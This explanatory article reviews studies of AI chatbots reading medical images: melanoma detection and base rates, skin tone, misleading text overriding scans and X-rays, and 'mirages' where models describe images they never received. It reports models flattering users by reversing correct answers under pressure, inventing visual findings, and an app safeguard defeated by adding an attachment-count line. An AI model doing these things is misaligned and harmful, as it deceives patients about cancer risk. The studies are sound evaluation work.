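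Rankings of the companies' models also change from one test to the next. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, ChatGPT-5 was 75% accurate at telling basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, from similar-looking conditions in ordinary photos, compared with 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on skin-type labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than ChatGPT 5.2. None of these studies included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5.5, which may well do better.

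### Melanoma: false alarms and missed cancers among 10,000 users

Early detection matters a great deal for melanoma, a skin cancer. Nearly all patients survive at least five years if it hasn't spread, compared with 35% once it has reached distant parts of the body, according to *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026).

Three models had to label each of 100 close-up photos "benign" or "malignant". Half the photos showed malignant lesions and half showed benign ones. Gemini 3 correctly identified 48% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and 94% of the benign ones (its specificity). GPT-5 and Grok 4 had similar sensitivities, at 48% and 52%, but a specificity of only 82%. Several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to choose a label.

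Suppose 10,000 people each send Gemini 3 a photo of one suspicious spot, and 50 of them (0.5%) have melanoma. That prevalence is an assumption. The American Cancer Society projects about 112,000 new US melanomas in 2026, or roughly 3 per 10,000 residents, but people who photograph a spot probably have more reason to worry than the average resident. If Gemini 3 performs as it did in the test, then:

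missed melanomas = 50 × (1 − 0.48) = 26

false alarms = 9,950 × (1 − 0.94) = 597

Gemini 3 would find 24 melanomas and raise 621 alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 26 would be correct. In the test itself, 24 of its 27 alarms were correct. The sensitivity and specificity are the same in both calculations, and the difference comes entirely from how common melanoma is:

| Melanomas per 10,000 users | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
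|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 26 | 597 | 4% |
| 500 | 240 | 260 | 570 | 30% |
| 5,000, as in the test | 2,400 | 2,600 | 300 | 89% |

A "benign" answer also adds little reassurance. In the first row, a user's risk is 1 in 200 before sending the photo and still about 1 in 360 after that answer. Gemini 3 also reported an average confidence of 85% when it missed a cancer, so the 26 people with missed melanomas would probably see no sign of doubt.

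These numbers are rough. With only 50 cancers in the test, Gemini 3's true sensitivity could plausibly be from 35% to 62%, which would mean 19 to 33 missed melanomas. The estimated number of false alarms may be too high, because doctors had found all the benign lesions in the test suspicious enough to biopsy. A specificity of 99% on ordinary moles would cut the 597 false alarms to about 100.

Other tests give quite different figures. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi*, the older ChatGPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 79.4% on ordinary photos. Among the same 10,000 users, it would miss about 5 melanomas and raise about 2,050 false alarms. An older model's much higher sensitivity suggests that the choice of photos matters as much as the model. The melanoma patients in that study were 65 years old on average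 and those with nevi were 40, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Missing a melanoma is far worse than making an unnecessary appointment, so ChatGPT-4o's balance of these errors looks better. But 2,000 extra appointments delay care for other people. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, cite an average wait of 50 days for a new dermatology patient in the United States.

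A top-3 score hides this trade-off, because a list containing both melanoma and a harmless mole gets full credit whichever one the user has, even if the right answer comes third. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* (2025) used 100 images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. GPT-5 included melanoma among its three suggestions for every melanoma, but labelled only 56% of them malignant when it had to choose. The user still has to decide whether to see a doctor, and the cards in Google's experiment helped least with that decision.

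Health insurers in the Netherlands have paid for a skin cancer app since 2019. It classifies photos as low, medium or high risk, with dermatologists available for support. The Hospitalist reports that 18,960 users were more likely than 56,880 non-users to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous condition, but also with a harmless growth. The app may have found cancers that people would otherwise have missed. However, people who are already worried about their skin are more likely to use such an app and to see a doctor anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the app.

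### Accuracy on darker skin

Photo collections used to train skin models have mostly shown light skin, and several older systems were less accurate on dark skin. The evidence on whether current chatbots have the same problem is mixed.

Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and three skin apps on 102 photos of biopsied lesions. Together they were right 25.0% of the time for the lightest skin types, 22.1% for the middle group and 18.4% for the darkest. Accuracy fell with darker skin, as expected, but the gap between the lightest and darkest groups was nine correct answers out of 136, which chance could easily produce. The low accuracy in all three groups was a larger problem. Sensitivity for cancer was 43% in the lightest group, 56% in the middle one and 41% in the darkest,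 but these differences weren't statistically significant.

Frederickson and colleagues ran a bigger test of GPT-5.2, with 92 lesions in each of five skin-tone groups. Given only images taken through a magnifying instrument, it included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. The researchers found no systematic decline on darker skin, either in this task or when GPT-5.2 had to label lesions benign or malignant.

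Similar accuracy can mean different kinds of error. On the benign-or-malignant task, GPT-5.2 detected 79% of the malignant lesions in the group with the darkest skin but 48% in the group with the lightest. It correctly classified 52% of the benign lesions in the darkest group and 64% in the lightest. If this pattern holds, people with dark skin would get more false alarms and people with light skin more false reassurance. However, the groups are small, and the researchers found no significant differences on a score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct.

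The mix of diseases may affect accuracy more than skin colour does. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports that skin tone had only a small effect on the collection Shah and Agarwal used, and attributes more of the loss in accuracy to differences in which diseases the photos show. Users with dark skin may still get less accurate results, because diseases also vary between populations. For instance, melanoma on the palms or soles or under the nails makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, so a model that is poor at recognising it will serve them worse even if skin colour has no effect on its accuracy.

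Lutton notes that Google's randomised experiment didn't account for skin tone. Even if the app's suggestions were perfect, users with dark skin could be at a disadvantage, because they might dismiss the right condition when the picture shows a red rash on pale skin. In the California study, people relied heavily on comparing their own skin with the textbook pictures, and Shah and Agarwal cite a count in which the two darkest skin types made up only 10.5% of skin images in medical textbooks.

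## When the user's words override the image: skin-type labels and back-pain scans

On the hospital skin cases, a referring doctor's note helped GPT-4.1 overall but turned some of its right answers wrong. Chatbot users also send text with their photos, and some of it is wrong. Two 2026 experiments tested how misleading text affects the answer. One gave chatbots the wrong skin type for a photograph, and the other paired back-pain scans with misleading histories.

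### Four prompts for every photograph

Bhagwat and colleagues used 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from 570 patients at Stanford clinics. The collection sorts the photos into three groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that burns easily) to type VI (very dark skin).

The researchers sent each photo to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times, always in a new conversation, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. One prompt left out the skin type, one gave the collection's own label, and the other two each gave a wrong label. This produced 5,248 answers.

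This within-image design compares answers about the same photo, so only the label and the chatbot's random variation could make them differ. If some photos had come with labels and others without, harder lesions or worse lighting could also have caused a difference in accuracy.

| Prompt | ChatGPT: correct diagnosis first | ChatGPT: in top three | Gemini: correct diagnosis first | Gemini: in top three |
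|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skin type | 23.0% | 45.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| The collection's label | 25.3% | 46.8% | 32.6% | 54.4% |
| A label one group away | 22.7% | 46.0% | 31.9% | 52.6% |

No label changed accuracy significantly, not even one that described the lightest skin as the darkest or the reverse. (The top-three figures for these opposite labels look worse, at 38.8% and 45.5%, but they cover only 415 of the photos, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

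The researchers also counted the cancers whose confirmed diagnosis was missing from the top three. Among the 97 cancers that could receive an opposite label, ChatGPT omitted 55 without a label and 63 with the opposite one, as ten dropped out of its lists and two came back. Gemini's total rose only from 42 to 43, as six dropped out and five came back.

The ChatGPT result is weak evidence of harm. If each of its 12 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, so we don't know how many cancers would have moved on or off the list if they had repeated the same prompt. Gemini's 11 changes almost cancelled out, which suggests that such movement is fairly common. An omitted diagnosis also isn't an all-clear, because the list could contain a different cancer. Without a label,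 both chatbots suggested a cancer for more than half of the benign lesions.

Stating the skin type therefore didn't help, and a badly wrong one might do some harm.

### Ten chatbots and two misleading histories

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2025 tests of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Doubao 1.6 Pro, and Qwen3 in two modes. The chatbots answered 25 written questions about low back pain, and experts judged 88.4% of their 1,816 recommendations accurate.

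The image test had only five cases. Three required a report on CT or MRI slices with no patient history. Specialists scored the reports from 1 (mostly wrong, or a severe hallucination) to 4 (full agreement with the reference diagnosis), and the average was 1.70.

The other two cases were adversarial. The history and test results pointed to one diagnosis, but the chatbot needed the scan to find a second condition. A score of 5 required both diagnoses and sound treatment advice, while a chatbot that found the main diagnosis but missed an important second one would typically get 3. The average score was 3.35. In one case, the notes mentioned a positive test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker associated with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. That was enough for most chatbots to name the disease, and they lost points mainly for missing what only the scan could show.

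Zhang and colleagues call this "textual masking" and conclude that the chatbots fitted their reading of the scan to the history. The finding is exploratory because it rests on only two cases and 20 answers. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots couldn't read the scans. They did badly on the three cases that had no history to mislead them, and text can't override a finding that the model never detected. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to show the chatbots the same two scans without the histories.

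### Did the images remove the disclaimers?

The study also found that the chatbots included medical disclaimers, such as a reminder to consult a doctor, in 207 of 250 answers to written questions (82.8%) but in only 14 of 50 answers about images (28%). Claude, Grok and the paid ChatGPT gave none with images. Gemini included them more often with images (3 of 5 answers) than with written questions (9 of 25).

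Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught models to react to words such as "tumor" but not to a picture of a spine. They didn't test this, and the written and image requests also differed in what they asked for. The written questions were ones a patient might ask, while three of the five image tasks called for a radiology report, which wouldn't normally tell its reader to see a doctor.

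Larger studies don't show a general loss of disclaimers with images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found disclaimers in 19.6% of answers about medical images and 12.4% of answers to written questions in 2023. They report about 1% for both in 2025, but their figures for individual models imply an average of about 10% for images, nearly all of it from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, older models included a disclaimer in 60.0% to 96.9% of answers.

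The results also depend heavily on whether advice to see a doctor is counted. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, while *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of text answers.

### Larger tests with chest X-rays

Better evidence that text can override an image comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 patients as normal or abnormal from an X-ray and clinical text. They then removed either the X-ray or the text, or swapped one of them for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

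| Input | GPT-5 accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Correct text, swapped X-ray | 82% | 82% |
| Correct X-ray, swapped text | 18% | 17% |

Once the models had the text, the X-ray made almost no difference. With the wrong text they did far worse than a coin toss, although they could read many of the X-rays correctly without any text.

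Irrelevant text lowered accuracy much less. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% and Gemini's from 86% to 85%. This may help explain the small effect of the skin-type labels, since a skin type gives far less information about the diagnosis than a report describing disease.

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether models' errors followed the text. They gave newer models 240 chest X-rays with 12 possible answers. GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note, and 10.8% with a note rewritten to suggest a different finding. When the misleading note turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer was the finding the note suggested 87.5% of the time, compared with about 9% if errors were spread evenly over the 11 wrong options. With a misleading arrow drawn on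 the X-ray, that share was 22%.

The models had to choose one of the 12 answers, so they couldn't reply that the note and the image disagreed. A chatbot can point out the disagreement, so the problem may be less severe in conversation.

### Why a model might follow the words

One possible explanation is a strong language prior, a model's learned expectation about what usually goes together. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models pictures such as a blue banana. When a model favoured "yellow", its internal activity generally still distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as strongly as when it favoured "blue". The colour information had reached the language model, but the expectation overrode it. However, a banana's colour is easy to encode, so the result doesn't show that information about a subtle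 change in a spine also reaches the language model.

A second explanation is that text usually provides stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models images and passages that supported different answers. A simple formula predicted the models' choices well:

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

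Here, s is the model's preference for the text's answer over the image's, in log-odds, so a positive value favours the text. The prior π₀ is its preference given only the question. The evidence terms e_T and e_V measure how far the text and the image each shift that preference on their own. The weights β_T and β_V are fitted to the data and describe how much each kind of evidence counts when the model has both.

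A model can follow the text even when it gives images more weight. On photos of everyday scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text only 0.675 times the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, so the text contributed almost twice as much (2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94). On scanned documents, the same calculation gave 0.95, and the model leaned towards the image.

The chest X-ray results fit this account. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image, so following the text was usually the better choice. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in counting. As the number of objects in a picture grew, models stopped correcting prompts that gave the wrong number.

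Models do not always favour text over images, however. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* that some models favoured the caption and others the picture. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) reports that the source a model relies on also changes with the task.

The third candidate is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four open models yes-or-no questions about real scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite, and in half the conversations the user also attached a fake prescription. The models reversed 80.1% of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. In one reply, Qwen3-VL changed its answer to no even though it dismissed the prescription and wrote that the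 scan "clearly shows both kidneys", so the error can't have come from failing to detect them.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Testing a model on the image alone shows whether it can read the finding. Barua and colleagues tested each input separately, which shows whether the text sways a model because it is strong evidence or because the model weights text heavily.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models for deference by keeping the words the same and changing who supposedly wrote them. LLaVA-Med followed a false finding about equally often whether it was attributed to a senior radiologist or a medical student. MedGemma deferred slightly more to the senior radiologist, but most of the influence apparently came from the text itself.

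Models may rely on text because it so often predicted the right answer in training, but none of these experiments tested this by retraining a model. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, do report that fine-tuning on medical data made deference worse. The deference studies by Ahmed and colleagues and by Bhowal and colleagues used small, open models, so current commercial chatbots may defer less.

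In the skin-type experiment, agreement with the user is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's ten lost cancers, because the prompt stated a skin type but no opinion about the lesion. In the back-pain cases, none of the three explanations can be distinguished from a simple failure to read the scan.

### When text should change the answer

Doctors use a patient's history too, and they are right to. In the hospital skin cases where the referring doctor's note suggested a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 got about 23 of every 100 cases right from the photos alone. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that adding the note made about 5 of those right answers wrong and about 29 of the 77 wrong answers right, bringing the total to 47. Ignoring the notes would have done much more harm than good. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that a model that ignores all context could resist misleading notes but would gain nothing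 from accurate ones.

A chatbot's description of what an image shows shouldn't depend on what the user says about it. The chatbot can use the user's words to adjust its estimate of how likely each diagnosis is, but only as far as the information in them justifies.

The positive HLA-B27 test is helpful context by this standard, because it adds information the scan can't show and makes ankylosing spondylitis more likely. It overrides the image if the chatbot then reports spinal changes that aren't in the scan, or leaves out a second condition that the scan shows.

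### "It's only a bruise"

Suppose a user sends a photo of a dark mole with a ragged border and writes "it's only a bruise". How much weight should the chatbot give that conclusion when the user offers no observation to support it?

odds of melanoma after the message = odds from the photo × P(message | melanoma) / P(message | bruise)

Suppose the photo alone suggests a 20% chance of melanoma and an 80% chance of a bruise, or odds of 1 to 4. If 45% of people with such a melanoma would write this message, compared with 90% of people with a bruise, the odds fall to 1 to 8. The chance of melanoma is still 11%, so the user should still see a doctor.

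Now suppose the user writes that the skin was clear until a car door hit it yesterday. If 1% of people with melanoma and 50% of those with a bruise could truthfully say so, the odds of melanoma fall to 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a specific fact can deserve far more weight than a confident opinion.

A good reply would therefore describe the colour and border as it would have without the message. It would say that the photo doesn't confirm a bruise, then ask whether there was an injury and when the mark appeared. If the user can't remember an injury, or had the mark before it, the chatbot should recommend a prompt appointment. If the mark appeared after a recent injury, the chatbot can explain that a bruise normally changes colour and fades within about two weeks, and that a mark that doesn't fade needs checking.

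A chatbot could mention the ragged border and still reassure the user, much as Qwen3-VL mentioned both kidneys, so an accurate description isn't enough. A developer could test for this by sending the mole photo with and without the comment, and a photo of a real bruise with the same comment, several times each. The comment has too much influence if adding it makes the advice about the mole less urgent, and the photo has too little if the chatbot gives the same answer for the mole and the bruise.

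In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) argue that a challenged model should re-examine the image and change its answer only if the evidence supports the change. Xu and colleagues raised resistance to pressure as high as 94.7% with a prompt that filters out social cues before the model answers. In the mole example, such a filter should remove the user's claim that "it's only a bruise" but keep the mention of the car door.

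Users can do something similar by sending the photo without a guess and adding the facts afterwards. They should also avoid arguing with an answer that worries them, because the models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues usually changed their answers when challenged.

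## Answers about images that were never received

In the chest X-ray tests, GPT-5 classified patients equally well with and without the X-ray, as long as it had the clinical text. The researchers removed those X-rays on purpose, but in everyday use an image can go missing because an upload fails, an app drops the file or the user forgets to attach it. A good chatbot would tell the user that no image arrived. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models usually describe the missing image as if they had received it.

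The Stanford team calls such a description a mirage. Unlike a hallucination, which adds an invented detail to a real photo, a mirage involves no photo, so the model has made up every visual detail, even those that happen to be true. Like other ungrounded answers, the diagnosis can still be right, so checking it doesn't reveal a mirage. But a mirage is much easier to prevent than a hallucination, because ordinary software can check whether a message has a file attached, whereas catching an invented blister requires interpreting the photo.

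### Two hundred questions without pictures

The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, and sent them to the models without the pictures. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. One question asks for the licence plate number shown. GPT-5 read each answer and judged whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

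The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, described images they had never received, or "mirages", more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, in textbook detail.

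The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as developers often do. Mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction probably raised the rates because it implies that there is visual evidence to use.

An automated judge can get such rates wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026; not the fake-prescription study) checked a judge that used the same instructions against human labels. People agreed with fewer than half of the judge's mirage verdicts, but the disagreements were mostly about answers to the wrong image. For blank images, agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phantom-0's rates are probably about right, because it has no images and so is closer to the blank case.

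Asadi and colleagues also noticed that models flagged missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer interface, which suggests that the apps have some safeguard. But the safeguard seemed to stop working when the researchers began their message with "Number of attachments: 1", and mirage rates in the apps became similar to those in the developer interface. A health app that adds such a line automatically could have the same problem.

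### Why invented findings tend to be serious

The Stanford team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent image: a skin mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times, always stating that it had one attachment.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The most frequent diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

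Ahmed and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a model has no image, it may answer as if it were averaging over the images that usually come with such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) ≈ sum over images of p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

People tend to publish medical pictures because they show something noteworthy. A typical mole in the training data may therefore look much more alarming than a typical mole on someone's arm. This is plausible, but the researchers assume the averaging without demonstrating it.

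The experiment tested only one model and one prompt wording, and asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages the model to name a disease. The results show the direction of the errors, but not how often a real user would get a false cancer warning.

### From a failed upload to a melanoma warning

Suppose a man photographs a mole in a skin app that runs on a general model.

1. His connection drops and the upload fails. The app still displays the photo, because there is a copy on his phone.
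2. The app fills in its usual template, which says that there is one attachment, and adds his question about whether the mole is dangerous. It doesn't check for the file.
3. The model receives only text. Nothing in the text contradicts the template, so it describes a typical worrying mole, with an uneven border and several colours.
4. After that description, melanoma is a likely diagnosis. The model names it and urges him to see a dermatologist within days.
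5. He reads the warning next to his own photo. Many harmless moles have a slightly uneven edge, so the description seems to fit.

The warning gives him no information about his mole, because the model was equally likely to produce it whether the mole was cancerous or harmless. If his risk was 1 in 200 before he asked, as in the earlier example of 10,000 users, it is still 1 in 200. If Gemini 3 had received his photo and given the same warning, his risk would have risen to about 1 in 26.

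False reassurance could do more harm. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and reported no acute abnormality. A person with pneumonia might delay seeking care after reading such a report.

The man could test the app by placing a coin beside the mole and asking what else is in the picture, without mentioning the coin.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

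mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. Average mirage scores were between 70% and 80% for each model and ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

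These scores are inflated because the formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses. With five options, random guessing gets 20% right, which alone would give a mirage score of 33% here. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies reduces GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The inflation is greater with yes-or-no questions, such as those the team used from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. If a model gets 70% right with images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of 71%.

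The paper also states that every model got more of its accuracy from text than from images on every benchmark. Its own results for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA seem to contradict this. The model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, so images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored from text alone.

### Medical exams with the images removed

Microsoft researchers had found a similar pattern a few months earlier. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, that pair a short case history with images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell 13 points on the *NEJM* questions but less than 4 on the *JAMA* ones.

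Some of these questions can be answered from the history alone, and a doctor might also be able to do so. The researchers therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response here, but it would make GPT-4o look like the worst model on a leaderboard.

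To find out how GPT-5 beat chance without the images, the team replaced the four wrong options in each question with unrelated ones from other questions. This made the test easier when GPT-5 had the image, and its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, its score fell to 20%, which is chance for five options. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on associations between the question and its original options, perhaps because copies of the questions were in its training data.

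Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so the result is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 was using the images, even if not reliably.

*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination. OpenAI's o3 answered 168 correctly with the images and 156 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 162 correctly with the images and 137 without, a statistically significant difference, and it improved most on questions with MRI scans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with the images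 than without.

Only members of the Japanese radiology society can download these questions, so the models are less likely to have memorised them, although the researchers couldn't rule that out. Two radiologists also rated the explanations that came with the answers, and both gave high ratings to those from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one brain tumour, the two models correctly described faint contrast enhancement and a small calcification, so they clearly could read some scans.

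The table compares these results, with mirage scores calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* questions | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 96% |
| Japanese radiology exam | o3 | 72% | 67% | 93% |
| Japanese radiology exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% | 85% |
| *NEJM* questions | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
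| *NEJM* questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

A high mirage score shows that a model that couldn't read images would still do well on the test, but it doesn't prove that the model being tested can't read them.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The Stanford team showed this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't accept images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the much larger vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

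The model must have learned which answers tend to be correct for which wordings. Asadi and colleagues suspect that some benchmarks contain hidden patterns left by the language models that helped write them. The radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 past questions, so the comparison is very little evidence about their skill.

Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the paper "damning" and argues that something must be deeply wrong if a model can take the top rank without images. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark but a much weaker one of the larger models, because the experiment doesn't show that they reached their scores the same way. The Stanford researchers themselves say they don't claim that models never use images.

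### Being told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this works by giving GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. One prompt was worded as if the image were there, and the other said that it had been removed and asked for a best guess.

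Asking for a guess lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better under the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects, better when asked to guess in 5, and equally well in 2. A benchmark designer who relies on asking a model to guess will therefore miss some questions that it can answer without the images. Hirano and colleagues also told the models there would be no images, so o3 might have scored above 67% if they hadn't.

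The Stanford team concludes that a model works differently when it answers as if an image were present, and picks up on patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That may be right, but they tested only one model this way. Asking GPT-5.1 to guess might also have made it reason less carefully.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside open models. They gave each model an image with several rewordings of the same question. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell the two apart. With matched pairs of answers from Qwen3-VL, the best classifier was right 96% of the time on radiology questions and 76% to 79% of the time on two other benchmarks.

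The researchers propose that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the wording of the question alone suggests the answer. At other times the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Removing clues from benchmark questions would help with the first cause but not the second. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't alter the model's internal activity to see whether the mirages went away.

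### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers every question without images. The researchers delete any question that at least one model got right, then test all the models with images on the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
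| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MicroVQA result is the most dramatic, and it would be easy to conclude that GPT-5.1 can really read only 15.4% of the microscope images. The method doesn't support that conclusion, because many deletions are down to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

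1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

So B-Clean would delete about 508 of the 1,042 questions even if their text held no clues to the answers. It actually deleted 802. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to 500 MicroVQA questions with five other models. It flagged 74% of the questions, and would have flagged 71% if the models had guessed at random.

The published counts allow another check. Without images, the three Stanford models answered 456, 468 and 335 questions correctly. If success on a question by one model had nothing to do with success by the others, about 219 questions would have survived:

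1,042 × (586 / 1,042) × (574 / 1,042) × (707 / 1,042) ≈ 219

The real number was 240. If every model had been able to answer some of the questions without the image, their correct answers would have overlapped much more, and more questions would have remained. This happened on the other two benchmarks, where 514 questions remained on one (354 expected) and 428 on the other (251 expected). On MicroVQA, though, whether a question was deleted is only weak evidence of whether it needs its image. Three other models would probably have left quite a different set.

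GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is also below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only the questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so the text of many of them probably points to a wrong answer. With only 240 questions, the shortfall could be partly due to chance.

B-Clean also removes most of the evidence that images help. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, a net gain of 185. With images, it answered only 37 of the questions that B-Clean kept correctly, so the other 148 of that gain, or 80%, came from questions that B-Clean deleted.

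Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend using them to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that changed places had similar scores. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about one percentage point, or five questions. It is more informative that all three models still scored 67% or more on that benchmark after cleaning, which they could hardly have done without using the images.

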